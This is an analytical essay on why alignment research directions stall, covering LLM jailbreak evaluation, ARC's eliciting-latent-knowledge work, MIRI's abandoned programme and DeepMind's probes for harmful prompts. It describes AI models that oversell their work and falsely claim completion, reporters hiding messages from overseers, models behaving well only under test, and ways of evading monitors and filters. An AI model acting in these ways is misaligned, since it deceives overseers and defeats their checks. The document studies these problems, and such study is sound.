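An image classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but a language model fails when its output is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge the output, and the judge can be wrong. If a developer uses the same judge to filter a model's answers, the system will pass the test by construction, even if some of its answers are harmful. Attacks on language models also have no natural equivalent of the 8-unit limit, so two teams may test their defences against attackers with very different powers.

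Finding the worst case is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker can change pixel values by tiny amounts and follow the loss step by step, but text consists of separate words and symbols, so automated searches work less well on it. Human experts still find failures that these searches miss. A defence may therefore score well only because the search was weak. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test. Later evaluations have shown that several published language-model defences were much weaker than they first seemed.

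When asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, Carlini agreed that it might, because a text contains far fewer numbers that an attacker can adjust. But he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, and he doubted that anyone could do this for a language model, so researchers might solve the problem for text without being able to confirm it.

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their pessimism. The first is that the field looks less successful only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that the old task was a simplification, but they say it let researchers compare methods, and they doubt that a field that can't make progress on a well-defined task will do better on a vague one.

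Another objection is that a language model has a simpler task. A classifier must label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, while a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. This would be an advantage if forbidden content were easy to recognise. The reply is that people can express the same knowledge in many ways, or split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent.

The other two objections are that companies now combine several layers of defence and that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that layered systems have protected users and that typical behaviour may have improved, but they argue that worst-case behaviour has barely changed, since most models still produce harmful output under some attack. They also worry that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and kept secret.

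How much this matters depends on the threat. A safeguard that makes most attackers give up after a day is useful even if an expert can get past it in a week. It is much less useful if one success could kill thousands of people, or if the first person to succeed can share the method with everyone. Developers who believe their deployed safeguards are improving could record how many hours skilled testers need to defeat each fixed version. This would measure the improvement, but the worst case would still be possible.

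### Persisting, restating the problem or designing around it

The case for persisting is stronger than the number of papers suggests. Few of the papers were serious attempts, most of the successful ones used the same approach, and Salvatore and colleagues have proposed a target that none of the developers of the networks they studied had aimed for. The task also suits AI agents, because a computer can score each attempt. The latest leaderboard entry dates from 2024, so there is little evidence about what today's agents could do. A reasonable milestone would be a network trained to have low-dimensional classes that scores above 73.7 percent with the same amount of computing as the current record-holder. Success would open up a new approach, while failure after several good attempts would count against the diagnosis.

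Restating the problem takes fewer resources. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test and designing attacks that preserve an image's meaning. For language models, Schwinn and colleagues recommend smaller questions with measurable answers, such as testing one type of harm at a time on models that anyone can download. Rando and colleagues want researchers to state in each paper whether they are studying a practical danger or trying to advance scientific understanding. A vague demonstration can be enough for the first purpose but not the second.

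Restating a problem can also make it easier by leaving out the part that mattered. Removing invalid images seems safe, since no network should have to call something a horse when people see a dog. Limiting attacks on a language model to a few changed words is riskier. It would give researchers a clean benchmark, but real attackers could ignore the limit.

Carlini recommends a third course, avoiding dependence on robustness at all. He advised alignment researchers not to choose a problem that includes the whole adversarial-example problem, because then "you're going to lose". One name for designs that follow this advice is *fault-tolerant alignment*. The designer assumes an attacker can fool every learned component and arranges the system so that fooling them does little damage.

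Suppose a filter wrongly passes one in every 1,000 dangerous requests, and that its errors are independent. Someone who can make 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one request through, compared with 1 percent for someone limited to ten. Limiting attempts therefore makes the system much safer without making the filter more robust. Requiring a person's approval before any irreversible action can help in a similar way.

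Training a model to earn high scores from a learned judge works like an attack on the judge, because the training searches for outputs that the judge rates too highly. A fault-tolerant design might stop the training early or check a sample of the outputs another way. Carlini studies deliberate attacks partly because they reveal the worst case, and if a determined attacker can't cause a failure, chance won't either. But a component that an attacker could easily fool may still work well enough where nothing is searching for its mistakes.

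Fault tolerance has its own weaknesses. A developer who releases a model for anyone to download can no longer limit the number of attempted attacks. Several layers of defence add little if the same input gets past them all, and a person who approves actions can be fooled too. Still, a group with only a year or two should probably put most of its effort into fault-tolerant designs. It can keep a small team working on robustness itself, because any success there would strengthen every layer.

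### Which other directions face the same difficulty

People cite adversarial robustness as a warning because it went badly, so it can't show how often long-running research directions eventually succeed. Directions that succeeded after ten slow years would support the opposite argument equally well.

Poor feedback, a common excuse for slow progress, doesn't explain the slow progress in adversarial robustness. The objective was clear, testing took little effort, and attackers could search for failures automatically, yet most published defences failed and the best results stalled. Other alignment researchers often lack all of these advantages. Their problems may turn out to be easier, but they will have more trouble noticing if a method doesn't work.

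The warning applies most directly to proposals that need a learned component to be right on every input a capable search could find. Examples are a monitor that must catch a model trying to evade it and a judge whose scores a model is trained to maximize over millions of steps. An interpretability tool that suggests hypotheses to researchers doesn't need to be this reliable, provided they check the hypotheses by other means. If one in ten of its suggestions is wrong, they lose some time on those but can still use the rest.

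## What failed worst-case attempts show: eliciting latent knowledge

Most of the evidence that proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) fail comes from arguments rather than experiments. Researchers proposed ways to train a model to report what it knows, then described situations in which each proposal would go wrong. Judging what these failures imply requires looking closely at how a proposal could fail.

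### The builder-breaker method

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recalls its reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes ARC's method as a game between a builder and a breaker, in which one person can play both parts.

The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, and a bad model that training could produce there instead of the intended one. This story has to be plausible, but it doesn't have to be likely. The builder may reply that the story contradicts itself or that training would avoid the bad model. If neither objection holds, the builder needs a new proposal.

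The game can end if the builder finds a method that nobody can break, which is then ready for experiments, or if the breaker finds a case that defeats every known method and makes the problem look impossible.

Christiano and colleagues give several reasons for working this way. They can test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They can also study failures that current models are too weak to show. A method that depends on people outsmarting the AI might stop working soon after AI overtakes them, and researchers might then have little time to find another. But testing ideas on paper doesn't show how often a failure would happen.

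### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The standard example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI runs the vault's machinery, often through sequences of actions too complicated for a person to follow. Part of the AI is a *predictor*, which uses camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions whose videos they would rate highly.

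One sequence of actions might protect the diamond, while another might let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. Both videos show a diamond, so people rate them equally. But the predictor could hardly have forecast the second video without taking the picture into account, and in that sense it has latent knowledge of the theft.

To access this knowledge, researchers could add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

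At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | A viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
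|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | Safe | Stolen | Safe |
| The diamond stays put but glare hides it | Stolen | Safe | Stolen |

The first two rows are good training examples, and both reporters get them right. The third is the case the owner cares about, but nobody can label it correctly by watching the video. If the fourth is included in the training data with the viewer's wrong label, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter because it copies the mistake.

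### Three proposals and their counterexamples

One proposal was to get better labels by having a trusted person run the vault by hand, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong.

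The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a better observer, one who checks all 100. This reporter scores perfectly on every trick a human operator can devise, but it misses a theft that depends on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The builder can then add AI assistants that teach people such facts. But ordinary training might produce a predictor that exploits the transistors using far less compute than any assistant would need to explain them. Christiano and colleagues want training with a solution to take only a little more compute than training without one, so this counterexample defeats the proposal too.

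Another proposal was to penalise reporters for computing time, because simulating a person takes a lot of work, while a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The counterexample is a predictor so large that translating it takes longer than simulating a person, since the person's picture of the world has a fixed size. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones, because a clever choice of training questions might still give the translator the advantage.

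A third proposal used the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor computes the theft before the final video, so a reporter that depends on the video looks suspicious. Training could penalise reporters for depending on late results.

The breaker defeats this by imagining a thief who rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, and only then steals the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is not yet certain. A reporter that answers as soon as either people's belief or the diamond's fate is settled can answer "safe" at that point. This reporter depends on fewer late results than an honest one, so the penalty favours it.

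### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then paid other people to try, in a contest it ran in January and February 2022 and described in *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win between $5,000 and $20,000 if it got past every counterexample ARC had listed, so that ARC needed a new assumption to break it. Good ideas that failed on a known counterexample could earn $1,000. The contest drew 197 proposals, and ARC awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. One winner, Jacob Hilton, later became ARC's vice-president of research.

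At least half the prizes went to versions of one idea, rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with another task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A human simulator reveals nothing about what is behind the fake picture, so its answers should help less.

But a dishonest reporter could hide messages to the second AI in its choice of words. Restricting the wording prevents this, and requiring consistent answers makes it harder to hide messages in other ways. The breaker then supposes that the reporter hides its messages in claims nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

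Another winner used a series of thefts in which a screen goes up in front of the camera faster each time. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, so viewers see nothing. The tenth theft is almost the same as the ninth, so an honest reporter's answers barely change, but a human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps.

This fails if the predictor's internal states don't vary smoothly with the world. For instance, a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit that greatly changes the meaning. An honest reporter's answer would then have to change sharply in response to that edit.

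The Alignment Research Center said that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much they would converge. The contest's 197 proposals therefore represent far fewer than 197 independent failures. Even if each proposal took two weeks of full-time work, which is only a guess, the total is less than eight researcher-years, including duplicated work. The convergence might mean that few good ideas remain, or that everyone started from the same description of the problem.

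### What repeated defeat implies

A proposal fails if there is one plausible counterexample, however unlikely the situation it describes. A hundred failed proposals therefore show that no known method works in every case people can think of. An unknown method might still do so, and some of the hundred might work on the systems that companies actually build.

If a proposal fails only when three independent pessimistic assumptions are all true, and each has an even chance of being true, the breaker wins the round even though the proposal would work seven times out of eight. The amount the breaker had to assume is therefore a guide to how a proposal would do in ordinary cases. By that standard, the contest made some progress, because ARC had to add assumptions to counter the winning proposals.

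The number of defeats is also less informative than it looks, because many of the counterexamples share the assumption that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating the predictor. If that is true of real systems, dozens of proposals fail together, but otherwise quite a few might work. This resembles the invented group whose eight approaches all needed a person to recognise a correct answer, except that here the critics make the doubtful assumption. Testing that assumption might reveal more about whether ELK is tractable than inventing another proposal would.

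Christiano and colleagues recorded forecasts in 2021, which makes the later record easier to judge. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25 percent chance that major progress within a year would change their whole picture. So even by his estimate, a year without such progress was likely.

How far it should have lowered his hopes depends on something he didn't specify. Suppose the chance of major progress was 40 percent if a solution was possible and 10 percent if it wasn't, which averages to his 25 percent. A year without major progress would then raise the chance of impossibility from 50 percent to

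(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60 percent

That is a modest change, and it applies only to the worst-case version of the problem. The chance that some imperfect method would work well enough in practice could stay almost the same.

### When a paper counterexample matters in practice

Some counterexamples are likely to occur in practice. For example, people who label thousands of videos will get some wrong, and each mistake that makes it into training favours the human simulator. A practical method has to handle these mistakes even if it isn't meant to work in the worst case.

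Others describe rare situations that a capable system would search for. Suppose one plan in 10,000 completely fools the camera, making the diamond look safer than it would under any plan that doesn't. A system that picks a plan at random will almost never choose one of these. A system that examines 1,000 plans and picks the one with the best video has about a 10 percent chance of finding one, and a system that examines 100,000 is almost certain to. Searching for good plans then also finds plans that fool the camera, much as an attack on an image classifier finds images that fool the classifier.

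Today's models already show a mild version of this problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The account relies on its author's experience and doesn't establish the cause, but this behavior is what you would expect if training rewarded work that looked good to a judge who couldn't check it properly.

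A group should sort its counterexamples by how likely they are to arise in practice before concluding anything from their number. A counterexample in which the predictor represents the world only as atoms might never apply to a real network, but one in which the model scores better by misleading its human grader deserves attention even if no one has yet seen it happen in full.

### Probabilities in place of worst cases

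Abram Demski suggests in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that people can play the same game without insisting on the worst case. The builder argues that a plan will *probably* work and lists the assumptions behind that claim. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, but the builder may reply that one is too improbable to matter, as long as the builder adds that to the list of assumptions.

A plan that needs four independent assumptions to hold, each 95 percent likely, has an 81 percent chance of working. If the breaker's story shows that one assumption is only 70 percent likely, the chance falls to 60 percent, but the plan may still be worth pursuing. Demski adds that one unlikely counterexample may point to many others like it, which together could be too probable to dismiss.

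Demski also proposes a *safety margin*, the number of assumptions that can fail without ruining the case for the plan. Suppose a plan needs any two of three independent assumptions, each 90 percent likely to be true. At least two will hold 97 percent of the time. A plan that needs two particular assumptions works only 81 percent of the time. Both plans would fail a worst-case game, so the game would not distinguish between them.

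A commenter objected that the worst-case method steers people away from the most promising solutions. Suppose developers take a model that has learned from ordinary data and reward it for approaching diamonds. A breaker points out that it might learn to pursue the reward signal instead. The commenter conjectured that the model would first learn to pursue diamonds, using the concept of a diamond it already had, and might then never develop the worse goal. Experiments could help settle this. A researcher who treats the breaker's story as decisive drops the simple training scheme and designs an elaborate one to avoid a danger that may not exist. After several rounds like this, the work may have little to do with real systems.

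Demski replied that the builder can make this argument, and that the game should work as a search in which people go back to unpromising ideas when they get stuck on the others. (In Wu's model, an uncertain solver also sometimes returns to approaches it had dropped.) Demski suggested that if people treat every counterexample as decisive, they may be playing the game wrong.

That defends the method in principle, but the objection still applies to a record of failures under worst-case rules. Those rules don't require researchers to return to an idea they rejected because of an improbable counterexample, so some discarded ideas may deserve another look. For ELK, the first to reconsider would be those ARC thought strongest, such as the penalty on computation time.

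### What experiments can and cannot add

Experiments on reading out what models know have gone better than the failed worst-case attempts would suggest. In Google DeepMind's tests, a linear probe beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful prompts. The probe was in effect a very simple reporter, and its success suggests that some facts are easy to translate from a model's activations into human terms.

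However, the researchers already knew which prompts were harmful, so they could train the probe on correct labels and check its answers. In the hard version of ELK, the people who provide the labels are mistaken. A probe that reported what a careful person would think could have done just as well on the researchers' test.

In a better test, researchers could train a reporter only on cases that non-experts can judge, then try it on cases that fool the non-experts but not the researchers. A direct translator would get most of these cases right, while a simulator of the non-experts would get most of them wrong. The test couldn't show what happens when a case fools everyone, but repeated success would make the counterexamples less worrying, and failure would show that at least one of them describes a real tendency.

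How much AI agents can help also depends on how easily their answers can be checked. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether agents could carry out alignment training that reduces failures such as deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. It chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already measure many of them, and it named ELK as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. Agents may therefore make fast progress on related problems while making none on ELK. A group should be careful not to count progress on those problems as progress on ELK.

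### From reporters to explanations

ARC gradually moved from designing reporters for ELK to looking for explanations of what happens inside a network. Suppose a training run yields an explanation of why the camera usually shows a diamond, namely that the diamond is there and light from it reaches the lens. If the camera one day shows a diamond for some other reason, an alarm could go off without anyone translating the model's knowledge into words. ARC calls this approach *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

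The explanations would be *heuristic arguments*, which estimate an answer from a system's structure without proving it. They don't have to make sense to people. A network with a trillion parameters might need an explanation about as large as the network itself, written in a formal language for an algorithm to read.

Progress was slow at first. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered a prize for two related mathematical problems, and it closed the contest with some useful submissions but no complete solution. David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical. ARC nevertheless drew attention on its site to his posts about the obstacles.

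He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because people write that way, and nothing in the network explains why they do. But if an explanation can include that as an unexplained fact, it might also include "the model behaves well in tests" as one, and then it wouldn't reveal when a model behaves well only because it is being tested.

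He also saw no way to direct the search to the right facts. A model might contain the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory that connects them. A search for the best explanation could waste enormous effort rediscovering gravity before it reached anything to do with deception.

A third obstacle arises in the original vault example. "The AI wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is very competent" explains the video equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or fakes the picture. ARC needs a rule that excludes explanations like this but allows ordinary ones such as "the shop has bread because its staff are good at their jobs". Matolcsi never found out how the rule would distinguish between them.

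### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. Eric Neyman wrote in ARC's *Competing with sampling* that the organisation was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022, and he credited most of this to the new goal.

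The estimate has to satisfy, on average,

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. For ε = 0.01 that means matching the accuracy of 10,000 random runs without taking much longer. The method must also be *mechanistic*, which roughly means that it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

Suppose a network outputs 1 on all of the 100 inputs someone tries, and a simple argument from its structure suggests that its average is zero. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method counts those 100 inputs and leaves its estimate for all the others at zero until an explanation justifies changing it. This is useful for a model that might behave well only during tests, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that acts normally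 until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling from earlier years would never reveal the problem.

Understanding a network's structure can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a rare risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating the combined risk directly would take around 10^18 random runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about 3 million runs.

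By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a method that worked for several problems about random mathematical objects, and it believed it had one for networks with random weights. It had made partial progress on two-layer networks with only the second layer trained. The random-weight case has since become the programme's leading example. Michael Winer of ARC writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that estimates for these networks often far outperform sampling, and ARC has opened a public contest to improve them.

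A random network has learned nothing, however, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. Trained networks are much harder to understand. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, collects models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that have learned simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one the researchers more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, according to a summary of *AlgZoo*. They didn't think the field was close to fully understanding the rest. Hilton's experiments on rare outputs used language models, but only ones with one to four layers.

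Winer acknowledges that ARC has no non-trivial example of finding structure in a trained system that it fully understands, and that it has spent very little time on real-world data. He writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". He partly answers Matolcsi's first obstacle by arguing that a method can learn about the world from samples, because nobody has optimised the world to fool us, as long as it doesn't learn about the model in the same way.

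### Whether ARC persisted, changed course or gave up

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, which he gives less than even odds.

He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. The case for trying anyway is that ARC's work would be a backup if current methods of alignment and control stop working before AI is broadly superhuman, which he guesses has a 20 to 30 percent chance of happening.

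He also acknowledges one of the main arguments against the project. Current methods could probably be pushed much further than they are now, so an AI takeover might happen because developers applied workable methods badly. In that case, people who improved those methods might do more good than people at ARC.

ARC moved away from designing reporters but kept the underlying problem of noticing when a model's behaviour looks good for a bad reason. The old counterexamples still guide the work. In 2022, several prize proposals failed because training might produce a human simulator with deliberately scrambled workings that no inspector could recognise. Winer proposes recording the network's structure while training builds it, before anything can be scrambled.

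The central difficulty of ELK remains, though. Neyman's scheme needs a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and he points out that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. This is very close to the vault with the fake picture. Anomaly detection might help, but Winer says he can't begin to articulate how it would work, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now. ARC may be right to attack the more concrete part first, but progress there is still weak evidence about the part it has put off.

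A change like this can also make it unclear how much failed effort to count. Suppose the invented group had spent 40 of its 100 effective researcher-years on reporters and 60 on explanations. All 100 would count as failed effort on the problem, but only 60 would count against explanations. The group could stay optimistic forever if it reset the count whenever it changed approach, but it would drop new ideas too soon if it counted all 100 against its newest approach.

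Christiano thinks that if the current bets fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. A clear failure would count heavily against explanations as an approach, but less against ELK itself, because researchers could still try the experiment with non-experts and the reporters that failed only in improbable scenarios.

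## When a group declares its own agenda unsuccessful

If the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) current approaches fail, most people will hear about it from ARC. When researchers publicly give up on their own agenda, their account is valuable evidence because they know what they tried, including ideas that failed before anyone wrote them up, and which experiments they did carelessly. They may also lose money, recruits and reputation by admitting failure, so they have good reason to be sure first.

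A group can give up on a direction that would have worked. People get tired of a problem, an important colleague leaves, or a newer idea seems more exciting. If the work is unpublished, outsiders can't easily tell whether the group stopped for one of these reasons or because the direction was a dead end.

How much a declaration of failure should count depends on how often a group would make one about a direction that still had promise. Suppose someone thinks a direction has an even chance of being hopeless. If its leaders would announce failure 60 percent of the time when it was hopeless and 10 percent of the time when it wasn't, an announcement raises the chance that it is hopeless to 86 percent. If fatigue and new interests would lead them to announce failure on a promising direction 30 percent of the time, an announcement raises that chance to only 67 percent.

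Many groups that lose hope in a direction probably move to other work without announcing it. Suppose a direction has a 50 percent chance of being intractable, and a group has a 10 percent chance of announcing failure if it is intractable and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. An announcement would then raise the chance of intractability to 83 percent, but silence would lower it only to 48 percent. The lack of an announcement is therefore very weak evidence that a direction is tractable.

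### MIRI's research push

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, probably made the best-known declaration of this kind in alignment research. Since 2014 it had worked on *agent foundations*, the mathematics of a reasoner that is part of, and smaller than, the world it reasons about. In 2017 it began a second programme, which became its largest.

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained that MIRI wanted new foundations for capable systems that people could understand and direct from the start, because ordinary training produces networks that are very hard to understand. The foundations had to apply as broadly as existing methods but could be less efficient. The staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

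Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon, and that some hoped it might eventually make progress possible on the whole list of basic alignment problems. He acknowledged that most outsiders would see no practical use in it. MIRI kept the technical details private, partly because it feared speeding up the development of dangerous AI.

Soares believed that this work, unlike agent foundations, could make good use of engineers from many backgrounds. MIRI set out to hire ten more researchers over 2018 and 2019. It reported only two hires by its 2018 fundraiser but eight a year later (MIRI 2019), with a ninth about to join, which would bring the research team to 20. It spent about $6 million in 2019, more than it had first planned, and $7.7 million in 2020. Part of the increase paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

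MIRI never published how many researcher-years it spent on the new programme, but staff numbers give a rough estimate. The team grew from about 11 people to 20, which comes to roughly 60 researcher-years from 2017 through 2020. If half to two thirds of that time went into it, which is only a guess, the programme used 30 to 40 researcher-years, well under half of what the invented group has spent.

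In December 2019 Soares was still hopeful. He had expected faster progress and was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions, but he described "steady progress" and expected more exciting results soon. MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

A year later, MIRI (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares explained that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought human-level AI might be close and didn't expect to be ready for it at the project's pace. Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because of mistakes in execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory.

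"Failed" described a decision about where two people should put their effort under a deadline. It meant something closer to "possible, but not in time" than to "impossible". Soares still had some hope in the theory. Some of the staff left, some moved to other experiments, and others tried to rescue the project.

The announcement also didn't cover agent foundations. MIRI listed two pieces of that work among its most interesting public research of 2020. *Cartesian frames* describe an agent and its environment without assuming a fixed boundary between them, and *infra-Bayesianism* deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner has considered. At least one reader still took the announcement to mean that MIRI was giving up its older style of research, and an employee explained that it wasn't.

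The group went from optimism to giving up within a year, which is a reason for some caution about insiders' judgment. They knew the work better than anyone, yet they had forecast it poorly. Perhaps 2020 brought decisive evidence, or perhaps they had been too hopeful before and were too gloomy afterwards. Outsiders can't tell which without access to the research.

### The move to policy and communication

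MIRI's leaders spent the next two years looking for a better plan and supporting the older programmes on a smaller scale. They also tried new technical work. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a team that started with three people in September 2022 and later added three more. Soares advised them loosely, talking with them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six, which Kwa found strange.

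In 2023 MIRI made policy and communication its priority, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its main reasons were that its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than those leaders had expected. Only the first reason is evidence about alignment research. The second might lead a group to make the same move even if it thought no worse of its research.

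MIRI (2025) described its main effort as raising an alarm about superintelligence, but said it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

MIRI still attracted funding after declaring its agenda unsuccessful. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, well short of the $6 million target. Two later gifts added $12.9 million. Previous donors gave 62 percent of the money from individuals in the fundraiser.

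MIRI's finances also made the 2020 announcement easier. It had received about $6.4 million that year, so it could skip its winter fundraiser and wait to ask for money until it had a new plan. A group that depended on its next grant would have risked much more by saying the same thing. The argument that such admissions are credible because groups risk something by making them therefore applies less to MIRI than to a poorer group.

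In late 2025 Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who stressed that he was speaking only for himself, looked back on the organisation's record. He called an ambitious research push that had produced essentially nothing "absolutely the right bet", because it had a chance of being amazing. He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so he may have meant the last part of the 2017 programme or a later attempt to revive it. He considered the agent foundations work a clear success.

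A project can be worth trying and still fail, but others can judge whether it was worth trying only if someone recorded its estimated chance of success beforehand. Sabien thought MIRI's staff were usually about right when they estimated a project's chance of success. But he gave no examples, and Soares's public statements in 2018 and 2019 were more hopeful than you would expect about a project unlikely to succeed.

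### Was alignment too hard, or was MIRI's approach poor?

Yudkowsky went on to argue that alignment was far beyond what people were likely to manage in time. Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this confidence seemed to rest largely on Yudkowsky's own experience working on the problem, and that society as a whole had spent very little effort on it. Christiano added that MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

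If that is true, MIRI would probably have failed whether alignment was easy or hard, so its failure is little evidence either way. Christiano's example was corrigibility, on which MIRI did publish some work. He didn't think MIRI's failure to find a "coherent formula" was much evidence that none could exist. Thornley and Nayebi have since proposed partial solutions, which gives his view some support, though neither has shown that theirs work in a powerful AI system.

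The model used for the invented direction also supports Christiano's view. With the same bounds of 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, 35 researcher-years had only an 18 percent chance of producing a solution. Someone who initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the problem was impossible should raise that to 23 percent after the failure. The declaration could justify a larger change if MIRI had found a specific obstacle, but MIRI didn't describe one.

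Christiano also objected to concluding that a problem is hopeless because a technique failed. To show that a research project will fail, a critic has to consider every way future researchers might carry it out, including ways nobody has thought of yet. He thought we mostly don't know how hard alignment is, and he agreed that people had chosen the problem because it was important, so nobody had made sure it was soluble.

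The best argument on MIRI's side is that few others had attempted anything similar. If most of the field avoids the hard part, as Wentworth claims, we may learn more from 35 researcher-years aimed directly at it than from hundreds spent elsewhere. One commenter on *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the alignment field, asked whether anyone outside MIRI had made a sustained and competent attempt.

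Other commenters there used the same fact to argue the opposite. One thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory as simple as those in physics. Another replied that only MIRI and a few academics had come close to trying, and that physics may also have looked confusing until people understood it. An early contributor to agent foundations enjoyed it as mathematics but saw little connection to the AI systems companies are building now.

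A researcher whom MIRI had once paid blamed the organisation more than the subject for the failure. The researcher said MIRI had made solid contributions but was insular, poorly organised and too ready to ignore earlier research. The researcher also complained that many people had taken MIRI's admission of defeat as proof that all similar work was doomed.

This is hard to settle because much of the evidence is private. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* observes that in some areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried or why it failed. Soares reported in 2018 that he had solved the original version of one problem on the agent foundations agenda, but he wasn't putting much time into writing papers. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) similarly complained that Yudkowsky's pessimism about all technical approaches seemed to depend on detailed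 intuitions he hadn't explained.

In its 2020 announcement, MIRI said that its leaders were already pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and that their own setback hadn't changed this. The setback is decent evidence that a small, committed team couldn't make one unusual approach work in about four years, but it is weak evidence about alignment in general. Whether other approaches are hopeless depends on the separate arguments against them.

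### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's decision to cut back on sparse autoencoders is easier to assess because the team published its experiments. Developers train a sparse autoencoder to reproduce a model's internal activity from a few active units, each ideally standing for one concept.

Smith and colleagues deliberately chose a test on which they expected the method to do well. A harmful-prompt detector that used only a few meaningful units should have been less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples, and so more likely to work on unfamiliar prompts. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The training set used four jailbreaks and the test set used two others. Both sets also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

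The team scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar types of prompt and at least 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. To find out why the autoencoders did worse, the team trained another probe on the autoencoders' reconstruction of the model's activity. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after extra training on chat data. So the autoencoders were losing information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

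They also reported a result in the method's favour. One autoencoder unit responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They corrected the data before making the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Without the autoencoder, the probe might have learned to detect question marks.

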